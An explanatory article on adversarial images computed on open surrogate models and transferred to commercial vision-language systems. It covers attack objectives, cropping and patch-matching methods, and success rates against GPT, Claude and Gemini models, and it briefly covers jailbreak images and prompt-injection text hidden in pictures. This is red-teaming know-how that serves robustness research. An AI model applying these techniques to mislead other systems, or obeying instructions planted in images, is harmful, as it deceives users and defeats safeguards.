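# Why adversarial images made on open models succeed or fail against commercial multimodal systems

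## What is a transferred image attack, and what does it meet inside a commercial system?

An adversarial image is a picture with small, calculated changes that make a machine-learning model misread it while a person notices little or nothing. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* says researchers discovered in 2014 that changes too faint to see could control the output of image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into fixed categories. In the researchers' best-known figure, a classifier labels several unrelated pictures as ostriches after they have been altered this way.

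The same weakness exists in vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. The best-known VLMs, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are commercial, and outsiders can use them only through an interface, without access to their internals. In a transferred image attack, the attacker computes the alteration on an open model, whose internals anyone can download, and then uploads the altered image to the commercial model. The open model is called the surrogate and the commercial model is called the target. An alteration "transfers" if it works on a model it was not computed on.

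As of 2026, images that make a model misdescribe what it is shown often transfer to commercial systems, but images meant to make a model comply with harmful requests mostly do not.

### Inside a vision-language model

A typical VLM has three parts, described here in the notation of *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). A vision encoder $\mathcal{E}_v$ turns the image $I$ into a sequence of vectors, $X = \mathcal{E}_v(I) = \{x_1, \dots, x_N\}$. A connector, or projector, $\mathcal{P}$ converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words, $Z = \mathcal{P}(X)$. The language model takes $Z$ and the user's text as input and generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google, the encoder is SigLIP and the language model is Gemma 2.

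Developers usually load a pretrained encoder and train only the connector from scratch for each language model, according to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026). Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) note in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that many VLMs use encoders such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and that these VLMs may inherit the encoders' vulnerabilities. The basic reason to expect any transfer is that two VLMs with very different language models can have similar encoders.

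Some models have no separate image encoder. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) describes "native" models that feed patches of the image straight into the language model. Google's *Image understanding* describes Gemini as "multimodal from the ground up", but that phrase doesn't establish how much of Gemini resembles the open encoders that attackers use to make adversarial images.

### The perturbation and its budget

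To a computer, a colour image is a long list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the original image $x$:

$$x_{adv} = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The symbol $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any color value in the image, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The usual budget in this literature is 16/255, or 16 steps on the 0–255 scale. If a pixel has red at 120, green at 200 and blue at 250, the attacker can set red anywhere from 104 to 136, green from 184 to 216, and blue from 234 to 255, where the scale ends.

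That is about 6% of the full range, which sounds too little to matter. But a modest image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 such numbers, and the attacker may shift every one of them at once. Suppose $J(x)$ is a score for how well the attack is doing, and $g_i$ is its gradient at number $i$, meaning how fast $J$ rises as that number rises. For small changes,

$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

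The best change within the budget moves each number by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score, which raises it by about $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$ in total. Random noise of the same size raises it far less, because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel.

The approximation holds only near the starting point, so attackers take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time:

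$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(x_t))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any number outside the budget or the 0–255 scale to the nearest permitted value. This is gradient ascent with a limit, but it is usually called projected gradient descent because raising $J$ is the same as lowering $-J$.

NVIDIA works through an example in which PaliGemma 2 sees a red traffic light and is asked whether to stop or go. Here $J$ is the model's raw score for "go" minus its raw score for "stop". At step 4 of 20, the scores were 13.1 for "stop" and 11.8 for "go", making "stop" nearly four times as likely. By step 8, "go" was ahead. At step 20, the scores were 13.7 for "go" and 5.6 for "stop", or odds of more than 3,000 to 1 in favor of "go". The same procedure could also make the model answer "eject", which the designer of a traffic system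 would have had no reason to plan for.

### What the attacker can reach

The traffic-light attack is white-box because NVIDIA had the whole model and could compute exact gradients. An attacker can't do this with a commercial target, but has two alternatives. A query-based attack sends the target many slightly different inputs and uses the answers to estimate which changes help. A transfer attack computes everything on surrogate models and, as *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) emphasises, needs no queries to the target while it builds the image.

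Queries cost money and can also attract attention. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and can warn and eventually cut off a customer whose requests keep scoring high. Its stated concern is biology and chemistry, so someone trying to get a castle misdescribed is unlikely to be cut off, though the risk is higher for someone repeatedly probing for dangerous instructions.

Attacks also differ in how specific their goal is. An untargeted attack succeeds if the answer is wrong in any way. A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong answer chosen in advance, which is harder to transfer. (The word is an unlucky one, since both kinds are aimed at a target model.)

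### Wrong descriptions and broken refusals

The simplest misdescription attack ignores the language model and works on the encoder's output, the image's embedding. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google’s Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, pushed the embedding as far as possible from where it started, on several surrogate encoders $f_1, \dots, f_N$ at once:

$$\max_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|f_i(x) - f_i(x_{nat})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_{nat}\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

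where $x_{nat}$ is the natural, unaltered image. The formula gives no destination, and the results were correspondingly odd. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, described a stone castle as two men.

A targeted version supplies the destination. Jia and colleagues pick a second image, $x_{tar}$, and pull the embedding of the altered picture towards that of the second one:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{D}_m\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x_{tar})\big)$$

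$\mathcal{D}_m$ measures how far apart two embeddings are on encoder $m$, for instance by the angle between them. If the attack transfers, a person still sees the first picture and the commercial model describes something like the second. Both formulas sum over several surrogates, because a perturbation that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. In a small test by Dong and colleagues, attacks made with one encoder fooled Bard on 0 to 5% of images, those made with two on 10 to 15%, and those made with all three on 20%. The test used only 20 images, so 5% is one image, but the increase is what one would expect.

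The other basic objective runs through the whole surrogate VLM and raises the probability of a chosen text. Write $y_1, \dots, y_L$ for the tokens of that text, $p$ for the user's question and $p_{g_i}$ for the probabilities that surrogate VLM $g_i$ assigns:

$$\max_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p_{g_i}(y_t \mid x, p, y_{<t}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_{nat}\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

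The inner sum is the logarithm of the probability that the surrogate generates the entire text, given the image and the question. Dong and colleagues also used this for misdescription, with a wrong description as the text. Lowering the probability of a correct description might not work, because a picture has many correct descriptions and a model steered away from one can generate another.

In a test on 100 images, attacks that shifted the image's embedding misled Bard 22% of the time, and attacks that raised the probability of a particular text misled it 10% of the time. The paper suggests that this is because encoders are similar across VLMs while language models differ a great deal. This explanation came after the fact and covers one result on one 2023 system, but it fits the way developers assemble VLMs.

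A jailbreak image typically uses the text objective, with the chosen text being something the model would otherwise refuse to write. The mathematics can therefore be identical to that of a misdescription attack, but a jailbreak image has to change which requests the target refuses, while a misdescription attack needs the target to misread the picture and then describe it as usual. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that existing gradient-based jailbreak images transfer poorly because their patterns overfit to a single surrogate.

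Readable instructions placed in a picture are another kind of attack, although news reports often confuse them with the others. The attacker puts a written order to the model on a sign or in a screenshot, without using a perturbation, surrogate or gradient. The attack depends on the model reading the picture *correctly* and then obeying words that did not come from its user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term indirect prompt injection for malicious instructions in third-party content generally. A success rate for such pictures is very weak evidence of how well perturbations transfer.

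### One upload, five stages

Suppose an attacker uploads a perturbed photograph of a castle, 2,048 pixels square, and asks a commercial system to describe it. The image typically passes through an input filter, preprocessing, a vision encoder, a safety-trained language model and an output filter. This order is partly inferred, because providers document some stages well and others hardly at all.

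**Input filter.** A separate classifier can reject the request before the main model answers. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes models that check both prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. OpenAI blocks uploads of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. Filters like these would pass a picture of a castle, perturbed or not, unless one of them looks for the noise itself. Microsoft's page does not specify whether its filter examines the uploaded file or the resized copy that the model gets, and resizing can change a perturbation considerably.

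**Preprocessing.** This is the best-documented step. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the default setting leaves the castle at full size, while the "high" setting shrinks it to 1,600 × 1,600 pixels. The older GPT-4o would shrink it to 768 × 768. Anthropic's *Vision* sets limits that work out to 1,932 × 1,932 for recent Claude models, and Anthropic publishes code for the calculation. Google's *Media resolution* gives its settings as token budgets, with at most 1,120 tokens for an image at the recommended level. The same file therefore becomes a different grid of pixels depending on the model and setting, and each resize blends neighbouring pixels, including the perturbation. OpenAI's guide gives the dimensions but not the blending formula. Resized values may also need rounding to whole numbers. Rounding has no useful gradient, so attackers have had to find ways around it.

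**Vision encoder.** OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that they cut images into patches 32 and 28 pixels square, respectively. But an attacker cannot read the embedding the encoder produces and has to guess at it from the wording of the system's description of the image.

**Safety-trained language model.** Commercial developers train their models to decline some requests. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developer trains the language model towards answers with a high predicted score. The language model learns to refuse because raters prefer refusals to harmful answers. This layer is separate from the filters, and OpenAI tests it separately by running its jailbreak evaluations on GPT-6 Astra without the classifiers it uses in production. Anthropic's *Handle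 streaming refusals* lists refusals by the model itself as standard text responses, so an outsider has to read the response to recognise one.

An **output filter** is a final classifier that can stop or delete the answer. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes these filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. Some are always on, but the ones customers can adjust are off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards. A researcher who tests a recent Gemini model on its default settings therefore faces fewer filters than one who switches the adjustable ones on.

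The filters at either end do leave traces, which differ by company:

| Provider | Request rejected | Answer withheld or cut short |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 400 error, for any input that fails validation | Stop reason "refusal", with details that can name a policy category |
| Google | Block reason, which may be "unspecified" or "other" | Finish reason, often naming the type of filter; text removed |
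| Microsoft | 400 error | Finish reason "content_filter" |
| OpenAI | Error, after repeated high-risk requests | A delay, then no text |

Consumer apps may offer less evidence of which component rejected an image. When Dong and colleagues sent their 100 altered images to Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023, it rejected 30 of them, apparently because of the visible noise. They could not tell whether a filter or the model had detected the noise.

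A correct description of the image is the hardest outcome to interpret, because an outside tester can't tell why the attack failed. Resizing may have blurred the perturbation away, or the target's encoder may have too little in common with the surrogates. Successes can also mislead. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only sign is an error message in the data returned with the answer.

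## How often do images made on open models now mislead commercial ones, and what changed?

Researchers were fooling commercial vision services well before those services became conversational. The early services were classifiers that returned a list of labels for an uploaded picture. In 2016 Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and Ian Goodfellow used a few hundred queries to train imitations of classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, then computed perturbations on the imitations that also fooled the originals. The same year Yanpei Liu and three co-authors computed perturbations on open classifiers, without training imitations, and submitted the resulting images to Clarifai, a company that sold image labelling. It was fairly easy to get a wrong label but much harder to get a particular one. They got the label they wanted more often when they had used several open classifiers together.

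A VLM has no fixed list of labels, so attackers needed another way to specify the wrong answer they wanted. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, credit a 2023 method, AttackVLM, with the approach most later attacks adopted, pulling the altered image's embedding towards that of a second picture. This worked better than pulling it towards the embedding of a caption, but when Li and colleagues tried AttackVLM on three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, it succeeded on at most 2% of images.

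### Success rates in 2026

Success rates have since risen a great deal. In October 2026, Jia and colleagues published a comparison of eight attacks on six commercial models, using 1,000 pairs of photographs. Each attack altered the first photograph in a pair to try to make the commercial model describe the second. The model described the altered photograph and the real second one in at most 25 words each, and GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more, which roughly means the descriptions share a main subject, counted as a success.

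| Attack | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COA | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| AnyAttack | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| AdvDiffVLM | 11.2% | 11.6% | 6.8% | 5.5% | 27.7% | 32.4% | 15.9% |
| M-Attack | 21.9% | 28.5% | 31.2% | 30.9% | 42.5% | 53.5% | 34.8% |
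| FOA-Attack | 29.6% | 35.0% | 34.2% | 34.0% | 47.4% | 58.1% | 39.7% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 38.3% | 45.4% | 50.6% | 52.5% | 63.0% | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| MPCAttack | 39.0% | 45.3% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 62.1% | 72.4% | 58.9% |
| IAU-FOA | 67.2% | 69.6% | 78.9% | 77.6% | 74.4% | 82.2% | 75.0% |

IAU-FOA is Jia and colleagues' own method. AdvDiffVLM, which builds its images with a diffusion model, does not keep to the usual perturbation budget of 16/255. The other seven attacks, including M-Attack and IAU-FOA, had the same budget, number of steps and five surrogates, so the rise from 34.8% to 75.0% reflects better use of the surrogates.

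The near-zero figure for AnyAttack is uncertain. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 22 to 39% for AnyAttack on 1,000 pairs and newer models. The paper counts any similarity of 0.3 or more as a success, but this looser threshold can't explain the whole difference. AnyAttack's average similarity in the October comparison was 0.032 at best, so at most 11% of images could have reached 0.3. The rest of the gap must come from the images, the judge or the targets.

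Jia and colleagues also ran the three strongest attacks on five newer models in August 2026. IAU-FOA succeeded on 55.7% of pairs with GPT-5.6 Luna, 59.6% with GPT-5.6 Terra, 61.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% with Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The average was 66.7%, down from 75.0% for the older models, but part of the drop is due to three of the five newer models being OpenAI's, which were the hardest to mislead in both tests. Weighting each company equally raises the newer models' average to 71.9%. OpenAI's models did become harder to mislead, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to mislead than its predecessor.

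Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-v2, which is their own method, on still newer models. These are success rates at the 0.3 threshold, so they don't belong on the same scale as the table above:

| Target | 100 pairs | 100 pairs, two extra surrogates | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 83% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 99% | not tested |
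| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 99% | 88% |

An attack can count as a success even if the model's description matches the target picture only loosely. People had labelled each target picture with a few keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-6 Astra's description matched all of them for only 20% of the altered images in the first column, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's did for 48%.

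Success also depends on the budget. At 8/255, half the usual budget, M-Attack-v2 succeeded on 44 to 51% of pairs with the three GPT-6 models and 98% with Grok 4.7. At 4/255, it succeeded on at most 20% with the GPT-6 models, but still 57% with Grok. Changes made at 16/255 are sometimes visible to people. When Zhao and colleagues told participants to look for tampering, the participants identified 42% of the altered images and wrongly flagged only about 2% of the clean ones.

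### What was wrong with the earlier perturbations

Li and colleagues first collected images from AttackVLM, AnyAttack and SSA-CWA (the method behind the 2023 Bard study) that had failed to mislead commercial models. The pixel changes in these images followed a nearly uniform distribution. They had little structure, did not emphasize any part of the picture and contained little detail from the target.

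The commercial models often described these images vaguely, with words like "blurry" or "abstract". Li and colleagues put the share of vague answers at around 20%, but their breakdown varies widely. Vague answers made up 6 to 21% of the failures on GPT-4o, depending on the attack, and 45 to 76% on Gemini 2.0. So when an attack failed on Gemini, the perturbation had typically disturbed the description without replacing it, whereas most failed images on GPT-4o got a clear answer that wasn't the one the attacker wanted.

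They also found that matching the whole altered image to the whole target image brought the two embeddings closer together on the surrogates than any other matching scheme they tried. Yet these images had the lowest success rate on commercial models, because the optimizer had overfitted to the surrogates. It had found patterns that worked on those particular models but had little effect on others.

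### Matching random crops

M-Attack makes overfitting harder by never letting the optimizer see the same picture twice. At each step it cuts a random crop from the altered image, covering between half and all of it, and enlarges the crop to full size. It does the same to the target image and pulls the two crops together:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \cos\big(f_m(T_i(x+\delta)),\; f_m(T'_i(x_{tar}))\big)$$

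Here $f_1, \dots, f_M$ are the surrogate encoders, and $T_i$ and $T'_i$ are the random crops at step $i$. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A pattern that works only on the whole image in one exact position now scores badly on most steps. The detail that remains resembles the target in many different crops. Since large crops nearly always include the middle of the picture, this detail builds up there.

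M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o in a test of 100 images at the 0.3 threshold. AnyAttack, the best earlier method in the test, succeeded 42% of the time. M-Attack's success rate was 78% on Gemini 2.0 but only 29% on Claude 3.5.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of their method to see which mattered. Cropping only the altered image worked about as well as cropping both, while cropping only the target image made most attacks fail. Rotating or shifting the altered image also worked fairly well, presumably because both push part of the picture out of view. Changing its colours instead of cropping it did not work well.

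M-Attack has a weakness of its own, which Zhao and colleagues found by comparing the gradients from different crops. The cosine similarity between two crops' gradients on their shared pixels fell below 0.1 once the overlap dropped under 80%, even though heavily overlapping crops would be expected to produce similar gradients there. From one step of M-Attack to the next, the similarity was close to zero, meaning that the gradients guiding successive steps were nearly unrelated.

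They blame how vision transformers, the usual design for these encoders, process an image. A transformer divides the image into a fixed grid of square patches and turns each patch into one vector. If the crop moves by a few pixels, every patch contains a slightly different piece of the image, and the gradient changes everywhere. ResNet-50, an older kind of network without such a grid, gave consistent gradients when the crops overlapped.

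M-Attack-v2 therefore averages over $K$ crops of the altered image before each update. If the gradient from one crop has variance $\sigma^2$ around the true average direction, and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of different crops, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\right) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With ten crops and uncorrelated errors, the variance falls to 10% of the original. If the correlation is 0.2, it falls only to 28%, and no number of crops could bring it below 20%. In practice, the similarity between successive gradients rose from nearly zero to about 0.2, which is still low.

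The target side needed a different fix. A random crop of the altered image changes the view, but a random crop of the target changes the goal. If the target shows a child eating cake, one crop might contain mostly wallpaper. M-Attack-v2 makes only mild changes to the target and adds $P$ other pictures with similar content, retrieved from a database:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\cos\big(f(T_k(x+\delta)),\, y_0\big) + \frac{\lambda}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\cos\big(f(T_k(x+\delta)),\, y_p\big)\Big]$$

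where $y_0$ is the target's embedding, $y_1, \dots, y_P$ are those of the extra pictures, and $\lambda$ controls how much the extras count. The attack averages this over its surrogates and also carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps.

In Zhao and colleagues' ablation (a test that removes components one at a time), using a single crop lowered success on GPT-6 Luna from 58% to 44%, and also removing the extra pictures lowered it to 32%. Both drops are large, but the full attack scored 58% in this test and 76% on the same model in the main results. Given that 18-point gap and a sample of 100 pairs, differences of a few points between components mean very little.

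### Matching the parts of a picture

M-Attack and its successor compare one summary vector per crop. The encoder also produces a vector for every patch (196 for a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches), and these hold detail that the summary loses. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, introduced FOA-Attack, which uses these patch vectors.

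The difficulty is deciding which patch should resemble which. A dog may be on the left of one picture and on the right of the other, so comparing patches position by position would match dog with grass. FOA-Attack first groups similar patch vectors into a few clusters, giving centres $a_1, \dots, a_K$ for the altered image and $b_1, \dots, b_K$ for the target. (Here $K$ counts clusters instead of crops.) It then treats the matching as an optimal transport problem, which is the mathematics of moving goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest cost:

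$$\min_{P \ge 0} \; \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, c_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}, \;\; \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}$$

The cost $c_{ij} = 1 - \cos(a_i, b_j)$ is low when two clusters are alike, and $P_{ij}$ is how much of cluster $i$ the plan assigns to cluster $j$. Suppose each side has two clusters. The first cluster on side $a$ has costs of 0.2 and 0.7 to the two on side $b$, and the second has costs of 0.6 and 0.3. Matching first to first and second to second gives an average cost of (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25, while the crossed matching gives 0.65, so the optimal plan is the uncrossed one. The attack changes the pixels to reduce that cost, then solves the matching again at the next step.

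The constraints force every cluster to find a partner, including a patch of sky in a picture whose target has no sky. IAU-FOA replaces the strict rule with a penalty:

$$\min_{P \ge 0} \; \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}c_{ij} + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}(\log P_{ij} - 1) + \sum_i \rho_i\, d\Big(\sum_j P_{ij} \,\Big|\, \frac{1}{K}\Big) + \rho \sum_j d\Big(\sum_i P_{ij} \,\Big|\, \frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

The function $d(u|v) = u\log(u/v) - u + v$ is zero when a cluster sends or receives exactly its share and grows as the amount moves away from that share. The $\varepsilon$ term spreads the plan out a little, which makes it fast to compute. The important term is $\rho_i$, which is proportional to the quality of cluster $i$'s best available match. A cluster with a good match therefore has to use nearly its full share, while the patch of sky can leave most of its share unused.

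Jia and colleagues tested each component on 100 pairs and the six commercial models. The complete attack succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 81.2% with strict patch matching and 69.2% with no patch matching. In a test on three of the models, relaxing the constraints equally for all clusters gave no gain over strict matching. Relaxing them helped only when $\rho_i$ depended on the quality of the match.

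The complete attack's 85.5% is noticeably higher than its 75.0% on 1,000 pairs. Jia and colleagues also chose the attack's settings using 100-pair tests on these same commercial models, which may have inflated the 85.5%.

### Varying brightness and colour

The largest loss in that test came from removing something much simpler. At each step, IAU-FOA makes five copies of the altered image at different brightness levels, from a quarter of the original to four times it, and gives each copy a random colour tint:

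$$T(x)_{u,v,c} = \beta_c \cdot s \cdot x_{u,v,c}$$

$s$ is the brightness factor for the whole image, and $\beta_c$ is a separate factor for red, green or blue, between 0.5 and 1.5. With $s = 0.5$ and colour factors of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, a pixel with red, green and blue values of 120, 200 and 250 becomes 72, 100 and 100. The attack averages the gradients from all five copies, so a perturbation can't depend on exact pixel values.

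Without this variation, average success fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. On GPT-5.4 it fell from 81% to 50%.

This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that changing colours worked poorly, because they used colour changes in place of crops, whereas Jia and colleagues added them to an attack that already matched local detail. Colour changes cannot make the optimizer put target detail in every part of the picture, but they can stop it from relying on a surrogate's sensitivity to particular shades.

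Brightness and colour are also unlikely to be special. Jia and colleagues used Admix instead, an older technique that blends other pictures into the image during optimization, and got 81.8%, recovering 14.3 of the 18 points. Most of the benefit apparently comes from varying the image at all, and the last few points come from the choice of variation.

### Does a larger ensemble help?

Using several surrogates has been standard since the Bard study, and Li and colleagues found that using only one reduced M-Attack's success by 40%. They hypothesize that VLMs share certain features and that an ensemble steers the attack towards these. They also point out that encoders with small patches contribute fine detail, while those with large patches preserve the overall shape.

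Zhao and colleagues used M-Attack-v2 to test which surrogates to combine, with 100 pairs, three older targets and the same 0.3 threshold. Unlike CLIP encoders, DINOv2 encoders were trained only on images.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Two CLIP, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
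| Two CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Four CLIP, mixed patch sizes | 99% | 67% | 97% |

The four-encoder mixture is only slightly better than the best pair on GPT-4o and Gemini, and slightly worse on Claude. Its advantage is that the same image works on all three targets. An attacker who can't see inside the target doesn't know which pair to choose, and on Claude 3.7, the wrong patch size cut the success rate from 70% to 6%.

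Using surrogates that differ in more than patch size can also help. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes MPCAttack as combining features from models trained in different ways, to reduce the bias of any one surrogate. Its five surrogates are three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B, a small open VLM. When Zhao and colleagues added DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B to their own four CLIP encoders, success on the GPT-6 models rose by 7 to 14 points.

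Even so, the method matters more than the list of surrogates. M-Attack-v2 beat MPCAttack by 24 to 32 points on the GPT-6 models when it used the same five surrogates. Giving an older attack more surrogates may not help. M-Attack succeeded on 29.1% of pairs against GPT-5.4 with three surrogates in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and on 21.9% when Jia and colleagues ran it with five. The two groups used different target pictures, so this isn't evidence that the extra surrogates did harm, but they gave no obvious help.

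Nobody seems to know how best to weight the members of an ensemble either. FOA-Attack gives less weight to whichever encoder is improving fastest, so that the easy ones don't dominate, whereas IAU-FOA gives more weight to an encoder whose similarity score has just risen. Jia and colleagues report 85.5% for the newer rule, 80.0% for equal weights and 81.7% for random weights. Since random weights did slightly better than equal ones, part of the benefit may come from varying the weights.

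### The case against final-layer features

Most of these attacks use only the output of a vision encoder's last layer. Two papers from 2026 argue that this is the main limit on the attacks. An encoder's training objective applies most directly to its last layer, so that may be the layer most specific to that encoder.

Wang and colleagues' method, PRAF-Attack, keeps the final-layer objective and adds intermediate layers. To choose them, it computes the gradient from each candidate layer and compares its direction with the gradient from the final layers of the whole ensemble:

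$$S(n,l) = \cos\big(g_{global},\; g_n^{(l)}\big)$$

where $g_n^{(l)}$ is the gradient from layer $l$ of surrogate $n$. It takes high-ranking layers but skips some of the ranks, because neighbouring layers are often redundant. It then matches only the most similar patches in those layers, which is much cheaper than optimal transport. The attack also starts from a coarse version of the target picture and sharpens it in stages.

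Their ablation gives the most direct evidence for the final-layer argument. Removing the intermediate-layer selection reduced average success from 81.4% to 62.8% across 100 pairs and five models, three of them commercial. Success fell most on GPT-5.4, from 69% to 36%. Removing either of the other two components lowered success by about 4 or 5 points.

Nie and colleagues' O-Attack instead averages similarity over a block of late layers. It also randomly switches off parts of the surrogates during optimization and rewards agreement between them:

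$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\mu_v + \lambda_v \sigma_v^2 + \alpha\,\big(-\mu_t + \lambda_t \sigma_t^2\big)$$

Here $\mu_v$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are the mean and variance, across surrogates and crops, of the altered image's similarity to the target image. Likewise, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of a text score, which is the altered image's similarity to a caption of the target minus its similarity to a caption of the original. Suppose one perturbation scores 0.9 on one surrogate and 0.1 on another, and a second scores 0.5 on both. Both have a mean of 0.5, but the first has a variance of 0.16 and the second has a variance of zero, so the second ranks higher under the attack's objective.

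With three CLIP surrogates, O-Attack averaged 77.1% success on ten frontier commercial models at the 0.5 threshold, compared with 65.5% for M-Attack-v2 with four surrogates and 64.6% for MPCAttack with five. This is good evidence against simply adding more encoders, but weaker evidence about layers, because O-Attack changes several things at once. On six of the models, removing only the text guidance cut success from 81.4% to 64.2%, and removing only the random switching-off cut it to 71.2%.

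IAU-FOA is a counterexample to the strong version of the argument. In separate tests on GPT-5.4, the best older method each group tried succeeded around 40 to 45% of the time. PRAF-Attack raised this to 60.8% and O-Attack to 77.2%, both using layers before the last. IAU-FOA reached 67.2% without selecting any intermediate layers, by relaxing the patch matching and varying the colours. Relying on the final layer looks like one of several ways to overfit to the surrogates, and an attack can compensate for it by other means.

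### Do commercial and open encoders share features?

All of this work assumes that commercial encoders have something in common with open ones. No outsider can check this directly. The closest anyone has come is to compare open surrogates with open targets. Nie and colleagues used a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

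Each row of $X$ is one layer's vector for a picture, after subtracting the average, and the matching row of $Y$ is another layer's vector for the same picture. The symbol $\|\cdot\|_F$ means the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is near 1 when pictures with similar vectors in one layer also have similar vectors in the other, even if the two layers' vectors have different lengths and meanings. With 1,000 pictures, some late layers of CLIP were more similar to the encoder of InternVL-3.5 than the two final layers were to each other. This supports using late layers, but both target models in the analysis were open.

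For commercial models the evidence is indirect. Attacks work better when the encoders are known to be related. O-Attack succeeded on 95.5% of pairs with LLaVA 1.6, an open model with a CLIP encoder, and on an average of 77.1% with the ten commercial models. For the older M-Attack the gap was about twice as large, 73.9% against 36.2%. The gap narrows partly because success rates can't exceed 100%, but the narrowing also suggests that newer attacks depend less on the encoders being closely related.

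In the table of surrogate pairs, images made on two DINOv2 encoders misled GPT-4o 91% of the time. DINOv2 never learned from captions, so commercial models can't be vulnerable only because they contain something like CLIP. Different kinds of training can produce whatever these encoders share. The same pair misled Claude 3.7 only 5% of the time, so the overlap is far from universal. Claude's weakness to surrogates with 32-pixel patches is consistent with its encoder also using large patches (Anthropic now discloses patches 28 pixels square), but 100 image pairs are too few to establish that.

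The vulnerability seems to lie in vision rather than in the reasoning that follows. If the encoder has already passed on a description of the wrong scene, more reasoning about that scene doesn't help much. M-Attack succeeded on 94% of images with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, almost the same as with GPT-4o. When Nie and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high, O-Attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%.

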